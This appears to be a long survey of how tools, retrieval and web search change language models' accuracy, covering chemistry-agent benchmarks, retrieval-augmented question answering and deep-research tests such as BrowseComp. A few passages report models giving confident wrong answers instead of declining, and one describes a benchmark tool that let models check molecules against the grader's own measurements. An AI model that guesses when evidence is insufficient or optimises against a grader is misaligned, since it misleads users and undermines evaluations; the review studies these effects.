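To measure what the tools added, Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 alone. Four expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. The team shuffled the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's in a plainer style so the chemists could not easily tell which system had written each one.

The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4 alone, so the tools closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The two systems scored about the same for quality of reasoning, which is consistent with the tools improving GPT-4's facts but not its reasoning. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks about well-known substances such as paracetamol, where it could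 answer from memory.

Bran and colleagues also had a second copy of GPT-4, which they called EvaluatorGPT, grade the answers as a teacher would. On average, it gave higher grades to GPT-4 without tools. The tools therefore nearly doubled the score or lowered it, depending on the grader.

One task was to find a way to make a known catalyst. The chemists rated ChemCrow's short plan highly. GPT-4's plan was long, included needless steps and did not lead to the catalyst. EvaluatorGPT still gave GPT-4 the higher grade and wrote that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

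EvaluatorGPT had the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it was grading. It could not detect false chemistry, so it gave high scores to answers that were fluent and looked complete. Adding more tasks would not have fixed this, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent bias toward wrong answers. In a specialist field, a grader needs at least the knowledge that the tools supply, or it may miss the gain from them altogether.

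The chemists' grades also have limits, because Bran and colleagues developed the tasks to test the use of chemistry tools and told ChemCrow to prefer its tools to its own knowledge. The fourteen tasks show that tools can help a great deal, but not how often they would help in ordinary chemical work.

Automated graders have improved since then, most clearly where answers are simple. *ChemOrch* (2025) reports up to 99.75 percent agreement between people and a language model on yes-or-no questions about molecular properties. On open-ended answers, the correlation between their scores was about 0.80, which leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. In *ChemExplain* (2026), three newer models reached agreement of 0.92 to 0.95 with chemists, where 1 is perfect. But they were rating the quality of 600 questions, which may be easier than judging whether an answer is right.

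### Specialist tasks and exam questions

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) avoided the grading problem by using questions with known answers. They repaired ChemCrow's tools and extended the set to 29, then tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without them. The specialist tasks involved molecules written in SMILES, and the general questions came from high school, college and graduate-level tests. Scores are percentages.

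| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its structure | 0.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Work back from a product to its ingredients | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| High school and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
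| College calculation questions | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

On the specialist tasks, the language model mostly passed the question to the right program and reported the result. Leading specialised programs scored 78 percent on predicting products and 42 percent on working back from a product to its ingredients without a language model, almost exactly what the two language models scored with tools. The choice of language model hardly mattered. Yu and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's errors on these tasks with a chemist and traced more than 99 percent of them to the tools, mainly to wrong predictions by neural networks.

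On the high school and college questions, more than 90 percent of the errors were in GPT-4o's reasoning. One question asked what remains after 1.0 gram of rubidium reacts with 1.0 gram of bromine. GPT-4o used Python to calculate the amounts, 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. It then correctly worked out that the rubidium would use up 0.00585 moles of bromine and that this was less than the amount available. About 65 milligrams of bromine must therefore be left over, but GPT-4o concluded that the bromine would run out first.

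On another question, GPT-4o set up the calculation incorrectly. It had to find the difference in frequency between two carbon signals on a 600-megahertz spectrometer, an instrument that measures how atomic nuclei respond to radio waves. Python multiplied 51.2 by 600 and returned 30,720 hertz. But 600 megahertz is the frequency at which hydrogen responds, and carbon responds at about a quarter of that, so the correct answer was about 7,730 hertz.

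Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons why tools did not help with general questions. A model that has to choose tools, format its requests and interpret the results may lose track of the main problem. Tool output can also be wrong or confusing. When GPT-4o used a search tool to find which of four elements had the lowest electron affinity (roughly, how strongly an atom attracts an extra electron), the tool returned silicon instead of calcium, and GPT-4o accepted the result.

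They did not test these explanations directly, but one of their experiments suggests that unfamiliarity with the tools caused part of the loss. When the prompt included five worked examples, Claude's score with tools on the high school and college questions rose from 70.0 to 82.9 percent, above the 78.6 percent it scored with the examples but no tools. GPT-4o improved too, but still scored 3.3 points lower with tools than without.

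The losses are also less certain than the gains on specialist tasks. GPT-4o's drop of 9.5 points on the high school and college questions is about seven questions out of 70. Yu and colleagues had also already removed questions that every model answered correctly in early tests. Still, scores fell in five of the six comparisons on general questions. The exception was Claude on calculation questions, where it often used Python.

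### Newer models with chemistry software

In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 current open models on 1,078 research tasks with 75 chemistry tools, and again with all tool calls switched off. Programs graded the results. Every model's score at least doubled with tools. The best model, GLM-5.3, rose from 23.9 to 54.5 percent of the available credit, which closed 40 percent of the gap to full marks. A few tasks require running experiments or simulations, so a model without tools could hardly score on them, but they account for less than 3 points of GLM-5.3's gain.

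The 14 models' scores spanned about 11 points without tools and 24 points with them. The models differed more in how well they used the software than in how much chemistry they could do unaided.

*MolDesignBench* (Jeong, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 17 tools for designing molecules. The table shows the percentage of requests that four of the models handled correctly.

| Model | New molecule, no tools | New molecule, tools | Modified molecule, no tools | Modified molecule, tools |
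|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 38 | 17 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| InternLM-S1 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 10 |

With tools, InternLM-S1, a model specialised in science, improved very little on one task and did worse on the other. Ether0, a chemistry model, never called a tool. The general-purpose models improved a lot, but one of the tools calculates all 15 properties used for grading, so the models could check a molecule against the grader's own measurements before submitting it. A chemist working on a real drug project cannot do this.

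Neither study repeats Yu and colleagues' test on general questions, so it is not known whether tools still lower scores on them. Tools may have little left to add there. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* reports that the best models, on average, already outperformed the best chemists in the study on more than 2,700 questions, although the models struggled with some basic tasks.

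In materials science, specialist software can perform about as well without a language model as with one. In *MADE*, Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026) simulated searches for new stable compounds of three to five metals, allowing 50 proposals per search. When GPT-5.1 chose only the mix of metals and a program placed the atoms at random, about 12 percent of proposals were new and stable, roughly the same as when the mix was random too. When a program that generates realistic crystal structures replaced the random placement, the figure rose to 26 percent. GPT-5.1 reached 40 percent when it could also call a tool that estimates a structure's energy, which indicates how stable it is. A fixed procedure that used the structure generator and the energy estimates, with no language model, reached 39 percent.

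GPT-5.1's choices mattered more when the search covered more metals or the standard for stability was stricter. Near the cutoff for stability, small errors in the energy estimates can put the wrong candidates first, so ranking by energy alone works less well. All these results are simulated, and a compound counted as stable if a second energy model predicted that it was.

### Knowing which result matters

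Jeong and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the software's contribution from the model's. Their original requests read like project briefs and only imply some requirements, such as roughly how large or soluble the molecule should be, which a chemist would know from the description. In a second version, they replaced the brief with a list of every property and its permitted range. With the same tools, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 19 to 35 percent for new molecules and from 25 to 38 percent for modified ones. These gains of 16 and 13 points were larger than the 11 points that the tools had added on each task.

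The software could calculate a property on request, but the model first needed knowledge of which properties mattered. In the medical cases, doctors provided this kind of knowledge in their instructions for reading patient records.

A model may see the relevant result and still give it too little weight. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from measurements. A tool showed that the model's preferred structure had the wrong chemical formula, but the model still ranked that structure first and one with the right formula second. In another task, GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might disable the catalyst but dismissed the idea as speculative. It predicted that the reaction would yield 80 percent of the possible product, but the measured yield was 0.5 percent.

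Choosing what to test also takes judgement, and the models that did best overall were not the best at it. In one set of tasks, models had to find good reaction conditions within a limited number of experiments. The ingredient triphenylphosphine gave the highest average yield in most of these tasks, but the three top-ranked models started with other options and rarely tried it. Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranked twelfth overall, scored best on this kind of task.

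A model should reject a request that has no solution. Seven of Liu and colleagues' design tasks were impossible, but the models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these, sometimes after concluding that a requirement could not be met. In Jeong and colleagues' test, one request in ten was impossible, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 2 percent of these, with or without tools.

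## Rare and recent facts: retrieval for question answering

Many of the facts that language models lack are written down somewhere. A model that cannot recall where a minor novelist was born will not find out by reasoning longer, and a model whose training ended in June cannot recall an election held in July. Retrieval-augmented generation adds to a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights alone, by fetching passages from a document store and placing them in the prompt before the model answers.

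### How a passage reaches the prompt

Suppose someone asks who designed the Harrow Lane footbridge, an imaginary bridge that appears only in a town archive. A typical system works in five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, the software splits the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
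3. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software finds the passages whose vectors are nearest to it.
4. The harness puts those passages into the prompt along with the question.
5. The model answers.

"Nearest" often means having the highest cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (length of q × length of d)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, and q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If q is (0.8, 0.6, 0), three passages from the archive might score as follows:

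| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Brandt designed the Harrow Lane footbridge, which opened in 1931. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| The Harrow Lane footbridge closed for repairs in 2019. | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Ada Brandt was born in Tampere. | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the first score is just 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If the harness fetches the top two passages, the model can take the answer from the first.

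A high-scoring passage resembles the question but may not help answer it. If the question asked where the bridge's designer was born, the model would need the third passage, which would probably still rank low because it never mentions the bridge. The system would need a second search, for Ada Brandt, and long chains of such searches are a harder problem.

BM25, an older search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. When Lewis and colleagues used it in place of vector search, the best score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, fell from 44.0 to 31.8 percent. On a fact-checking test whose claims centre on names, BM25 did slightly better than vector search, probably because an unusual name is easy to match word for word.

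### Training the reader or leaving it alone

The model that reads the passages and writes the answer is often called the reader. Lewis and colleagues trained a reader with 400 million weights, which scored 44.5 percent on Natural Questions, while a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval scored 36.6 percent. The two models had different weights, so comparing them cannot show how much retrieval adds to a fixed model.

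In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues kept the weights fixed. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the trained model who held each one. With Wikipedia passages from 2016, it named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly. With passages from 2018, it named 68 percent of the 2018 leaders. When the passages came from the wrong year, it named only 12 percent of the 2016 leaders and 4 percent of the 2018 leaders. Replacing the documents was therefore enough to change which year's leaders the model named.

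Two methods from 2023 left the language model's weights unchanged. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, put retrieved passages before the question and changed nothing else. They tested three sizes of LLaMA, Meta's open model, with two Wikipedia passages per question.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, wanted to use more passages than would fit in the context window. Their software runs the model once for each passage and averages the resulting probabilities for the next token, giving each passage a weight based on its similarity score s:

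weight = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all the passages fetched)

The top two passages about the footbridge get weights of 58 and 42 percent. If the model gives "Ada" a 90 percent chance after reading the first passage and a 10 percent chance after reading the second, the combined chance is 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1, about 56 percent. Averaging over random passages made predictions worse in the researchers' tests, so the benefit came from what the passages contained.

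Shi and colleagues also trained the retriever, which finds passages, to select ones that helped a language model predict text. They did not change the language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Model and retriever | Natural Questions, alone | With passages | TriviaQA, alone | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.3 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.0 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
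| LLaMA-33B | 13.7 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 62.7 |
| Codex, standard retriever | 40.6 | 44.7 | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| Codex, trained retriever | 40.6 | 45.5 | 73.6 | 77.3 |

The smallest LLaMA with retrieved passages scored twice as high on Natural Questions as the largest without them. On TriviaQA, it scored almost as high as the largest model. The models could already recall about half of the TriviaQA answers, so the passages helped less.

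Codex gained much less than LLaMA, and *REPLUG* makes Codex's gain on Natural Questions look larger by reporting 4.9 points as a 12 percent improvement over the original score. Codex's prompt also included 16 worked examples and LLaMA's had none, so some of LLaMA's low starting score may come from giving answers in the wrong form. LLaMA's answers had to match the answer key exactly, so "August 13, 1896" can be marked wrong if the key has "13 August 1896".

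### Popular and obscure subjects

Retrieval should help most with facts that appeared rarely in a model's training data. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who directed a given film or what city a given person was born in. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

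Larger models recalled more about popular subjects but hardly any more about obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights got 15 percent right, one with 20 billion got 16 percent, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19 percent. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name can suggest their country and red is a reasonable guess when the question asks for a colour.

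One retrieved paragraph helped more than a far larger model did. GPT-Neo, with only 2.7 billion weights, beat unaided GPT-3 on those 4,000 questions when it had a paragraph to read. GPT-3 also improved with retrieval, by about 7 points over the whole test. That modest net gain combines many corrections with a fair number of new mistakes:

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with a paragraph | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
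|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

GPT-3 answered one question in ten correctly without retrieval but incorrectly when given a retrieved paragraph, which usually did not contain the answer. These errors did the most harm on questions about popular subjects, where GPT-3 had little to gain from retrieval.

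A system that always chose correctly whether to search would have answered the first three groups correctly, or 51 percent of the questions. Mallen and colleagues approximated this by searching only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. Their best version reached 46.5 percent, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write a background paragraph before answering, so not all of the improvement came from skipping bad searches.

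PopQA is a limited test of ordinary questions. Mallen and colleagues generated its questions from a database with fixed templates, and people rarely ask who the parents are of someone whose page almost nobody visits. But the result explains why a model can seem well informed in conversation and still fail on questions about a local politician or a minor film.

### Search and error rates in recent models

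With search, models can now answer nearly all the short factual questions they would otherwise get wrong. SimpleQA is an OpenAI test of such questions, each with a single correct answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that, without search, o4-mini scores 24 percent and gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5, scores 22 percent. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which introduces a cleaned-up version of the test, reports that models with tools get almost everything right, and recommends the test only for measuring what models can recall.

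OpenAI also tested the same models on longer answers, with web browsing on and off. The results are in two 2025 charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. One of the tests, FActScore, breaks biographies into single claims and checks each one. The table shows the percentage of claims that were wrong.

| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on | Share of errors removed |
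|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 86% |

Without browsing, o4-mini made about ten times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking. With browsing, their error rates differed by about 4 percentage points, and o4-mini did slightly better than o3, a larger model. However, gpt-5-thinking had a lower error rate without browsing than o3 had with it, so better training did more for gpt-5-thinking than browsing did for o3.

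Error rates are higher on real users' requests. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and 4.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. The answers to these requests may be harder to find than biographical details, or the sources may be less reliable.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from several companies on recall and on search. Subtracting one score from the other would not give the gain from search, because the tests use different questions and the recall questions are ones that other models had found hard.

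| Model | Recall questions | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

Across all 15 models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 61 points on recall but only 24 on search. A small model with poor recall can therefore be a reasonable choice if it can search. Refusals to answer count as failures, so some low recall scores may reflect caution as well as lack of knowledge.

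Even so, the best model missed about one search question in six. Search leaves more errors here than on SimpleQA, where a single page usually contains the answer.

### Passages that do not settle the question

When a search fails, a good model would answer "I don't know." *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how often models do this. It defines a set of passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. The answer does not have to be true, so one can judge sufficiency without an answer key.

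One of their examples is the question of which year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passages name the publisher, the British Railways Board, and give its years of operation, 1963 to 2001. They are sufficient because a reader can combine the two facts to get 2001. Without the dates, they would be relevant but insufficient.

People judged the passages sufficient to answer 63 of 115 deliberately difficult questions and insufficient for the other 52. The table shows how often three models gave a wrong answer and how often they declined to answer.

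| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rarely wrong when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. When they did not, it gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time, and these cases accounted for 19 of its 21 wrong answers. GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers with sufficient passages and eight with insufficient ones.

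Joren and colleagues suspect that having any passages at all makes models more confident. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6 percent with it. Retrieval is partly meant to reduce refusals, since a model should answer once it has the facts. It does harm when a model that would have declined instead gives a wrong answer based on a passage that does not support any answer.

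Making the system decline to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, leading models were right in 35 to 62 percent of such cases. Some of these questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is often right. In other cases the passages supply one fact the model lacks, and the rest comes from its weights.

Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict when a language model's answer would be wrong. Its inputs are a label for whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question and the language model's own estimate that its answer is correct. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk of error is too high. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma did answer, this raised the share answered correctly by 2 to 10 percent, without changing the language models.

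Retraining the reader worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral, a small open model, on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". After this training, it declined at most 2.2 percent of questions that require several linked facts, down from 11.8 percent.

Models may guess partly because of how they are scored. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of the questions and got 75 percent wrong, while its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. OpenAI argues that most leaderboards reward guessing in this way.

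### Passages that contradict the model's memory

A passage can also give an answer that contradicts what the model learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on such passages, with different instructions about which to use. When a task required the models to follow the passage, what they had learned in training still interfered and they made more mistakes. When it required them to ignore the passage and answer from memory, the passage interfered, especially if it was plausible.

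The second effect can be large. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a test by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 had to rely on its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the prompt contained a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. On at least half of the questions, the model answered wrongly even though it had the right answer in its weights.

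Earlier studies got different results on how often models answer from memory when a passage contradicts it. In one, researchers swapped a name in the passage, and models still gave the remembered answer 47 percent of the time. In another, models gave the answer from a false passage 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. Swapping a name can make a passage incoherent, whereas the passages in the other study were fluent and consistent. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, adds that the same models are more likely to answer from memory when the prompt contains passages supporting each answer.

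Following the passage is often right, for example when a new president took office after the model's training ended and its memory is out of date. The model in Lewis and colleagues' experiment on world leaders relied on its documents, so it did well with current ones and badly with old ones. To choose correctly between a passage and its memory, a model needs some evidence about the passage, such as its date or publisher, which a store of bare passages may not include.

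### Errors of search and errors of reading

These failures call for different repairs, so it helps to know where each one started.

| What the passages contain | What the model does | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Gives a wrong answer or declines | Reading |
| No answer | Declines | Search |
| No answer | Gives a wrong answer | Search, then reading |
| A false or outdated answer | Repeats it | The document store or search, and reading if there were grounds for doubt |

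On PopQA, most of GPT-3's errors with retrieval began with a search that missed the answer. GPT-3 answered 59 percent of the questions wrong when it had a paragraph to read, and Mallen and colleagues' figures imply that the paragraph lacked the answer in about 88 percent of those cases. They fetched only one paragraph per question, so a wider search would have found more answers. A model that read better could also have avoided some of the errors where the paragraph lacked the answer, because GPT-3 had answered some of those questions correctly without a paragraph.

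Retrieval can also make a much stronger model less accurate. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 63 published claims, using the same prompt but varying the evidence. The model judged 81.0 percent of the claims correctly with no evidence, 38.1 percent with passages from a simple word-matching search, and 87.3 percent with passages that people had selected as the right evidence.

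The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck, since only the evidence changed, but this seems only partly right. The search found poor passages, but the model could have ignored them and kept its score of 81.0 percent. The test also allows a verdict of "not enough evidence", so the model may often have correctly answered that the passages did not settle the claim and been marked wrong. If so, the prompt is partly at fault, because it did not make clear whether to judge the claim or the passages.

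Ideal evidence, however, added only 6.3 points, which closed a third of the gap to a perfect score. On a second set of 55 claims, about climate change, it added 1.8 points, while the simple search lowered the score by 9.1 points. As with the calculator on school problems, the model could get most of the answers without the tool.

Some reading errors depend mainly on the order of the passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared two versions of a system that found the same passages for 99 of 100 claims but ordered them differently for 31. One version scored 65 percent and the other 61. Chance may account for much of this gap, because running one system twice on the same documents changed whether the verdict was correct for three of the 100 claims. A difference of a few points on a test of this size is weak evidence that one search method is better than another.

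## Hard web research: finding what is difficult to find

For most simple factual questions, one good search returns a page with the answer. Other questions give a searcher almost nothing to type in, although an answer is quick to check once found. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) quotes an example from BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of 1,266 such questions. The example asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

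Someone who already had the right title could confirm it by reading three biographies. Finding the title is much harder, because probably no page mentions all three facts together. Suppose the decade produced 500 short-lived series with six main actors each. Checking them in order could mean reading 3,000 biographies. A better searcher would start with the rarest clue and drop a series as soon as one clue failed. The model therefore needs a plan for finding the missing fact, and a search engine does not supply one.

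BrowseComp's question writers started with an answer, which could be a person, place or thing, and wrote a question from several facts that together fitted nothing else. They also checked that another person could not answer it within ten minutes and that OpenAI's models of the time failed on it.

Most early systems scored below 10 percent. Allabadi and colleagues tried an open-source agent that wrote one search query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It got none of 60 questions right. After they rewrote it to split each question into parts and keep searching as it learned more, it got six right.

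### Scores above 90 percent

The best scores are now above 90 percent. OpenAI reports 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several agents working together can score slightly higher. Steel.dev (2026), which compiles published results, lists 92.2 percent for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents running in parallel. R&D World (2026) gives 88.0 percent for Claude Mythos 5 as a single agent and 93.3 percent for its multi-agent version.

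These scores do not show how much search adds, because none comes with a score for the same model without search. However, OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) shows how much the search set-up matters when the model stays the same. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, varied the search engine and how many turns a model could search in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

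| Model | Search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 30.8 | 57.8 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 29.4 | 52.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 46.3 | 65.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 43.7 | 60.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 46.7 | 60.1 | 77.8 |

Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity scored 53 points higher with 25 turns than with one. The gap between the best and worst search engines narrowed from 14 points at five turns to 7 at 25, so more searching seems to have partly made up for a weaker engine. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5 with one turn but worse with 25.

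The one-turn scores are not a substitute for no-search scores. In one run that OpenRouter describes, the model used its only turn on two broad searches and never answered, although it might have guessed correctly without a search tool. The 25-turn runs in the table covered different samples, ranging from 567 to 1,241 questions, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

### The same model with a better retriever

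Web pages change, and companies do not disclose how their search engines rank them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents to allow a controlled comparison. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and had it look for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and finding missing ones. The team kept 830 questions and added misleading pages by searching Google for parts of each question. The final collection has 100,195 documents. The average question has about six documents with evidence and 76 misleading ones.

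Each model could call a search tool that returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The tool used either BM25, which matches words, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer vector-search model. A later version of the study, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), adds scores without search. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Vector search | Vector searches per question |
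|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

Each row shows one model with the same weights throughout. Replacing BM25 with vector search added between 7 points (Qwen3-32B) and 22 points (Claude Sonnet 4). Most models also made slightly fewer searches with vector search.

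With vector search for every model, scores ranged from 10.4 to 70.1 percent, a spread of 60 points. Some of that spread reflects what the models already knew, since GPT-5 answered 26.2 percent of the questions without searching. But vector search added 44 points for GPT-5 and only 9 for Qwen3-32B, so in this test the value of search depended more on the model than on the retriever. This might not hold for models of more similar ability, or with a worse retriever than BM25.

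A fairer comparison uses the same weights on both sides. The small open model gpt-oss-20B has adjustable reasoning effort. With vector search, moving from low to high effort raised the number of searches per question from 1.9 to 23.9 and the score from 13.4 to 34.6 percent, a gain of 21.2 points. At high effort, replacing BM25 with vector search raised the score from 21.1 to 34.6 percent, a gain of 13.5 points.

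The exact figures for o3 and GPT-5 may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained both models on BrowseComp questions, because they score so much higher without search than the other models do. o3 also proposed many of the documents in the fixed collection, which may therefore favour pages that o3 finds easily. Still, using a fixed collection does not seem to have made the test unrealistic. When GPT-5 used Google's search service instead, it scored 59.9 percent, between its scores with the two retrievers.

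### Writing queries and reading results

Chen and colleagues also tested the retrievers without a language model, using the whole question as the query. The first 100 documents from BM25 contained only 4.7 percent of the evidence documents. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for BM25, it made about 23 searches per question and so saw at most about 116 documents. These included 61.7 percent of the evidence documents, 13 times as many as BM25 found with the whole question in a similar number of results.

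Vector search found more of the evidence on its own. Given the whole question, it found 47.7 percent in its first 100 documents, and GPT-5's queries raised that to 79.0 percent. Breaking up the question well is therefore less important with a better retriever, but it still helped GPT-5 find much more.

To find out how well the models could read, Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave them all the evidence documents. GPT-4.1 then scored 93.5 percent. If that is the ceiling, the share of the gap that vector search closed for GPT-4.1 is

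(35.4 − 3.9) ÷ (93.5 − 3.9) = 35 percent

BM25 closed 12 percent of the gap. Most of GPT-4.1's errors therefore came from failing to find the evidence or to recognise it among the distractors.

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B scored 83.3 percent in the same test when it was given the right documents. That was 10 points behind GPT-4.1, and more than half of the difference came from questions whose documents did not fit in Qwen3-32B's context window. When it had to find the documents itself, it scored 10.4 percent because it searched too little. It made fewer than one search per question, even though the prompt told it to use the search tool.

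A further improvement to the tool helped GPT-4.1 more than Qwen3-32B. When the models could open a whole document instead of seeing only its beginning, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 10.4 to 11.7 percent. Qwen3-32B opened a document on only about one question in four.

### Searching, or checking a remembered answer

A model may also do well on BrowseComp because it remembers a likely answer and uses search to confirm it. The questions have not changed since 2025, and newer models know more of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that without tools, MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

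The researchers then removed all the evidence documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, so that searches could return only distractors. Six models averaged 26.1 percent with no search tool and 6.2 percent when searching this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 percent to 8.0. The researchers conclude that the models mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. But abandoning a guess that no document supports can be sensible, so this experiment alone does not show that the models search badly.

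The search records are better evidence. In more than half of the queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. Testing a guess is a reasonable way to do research, but when a search returned evidence for the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

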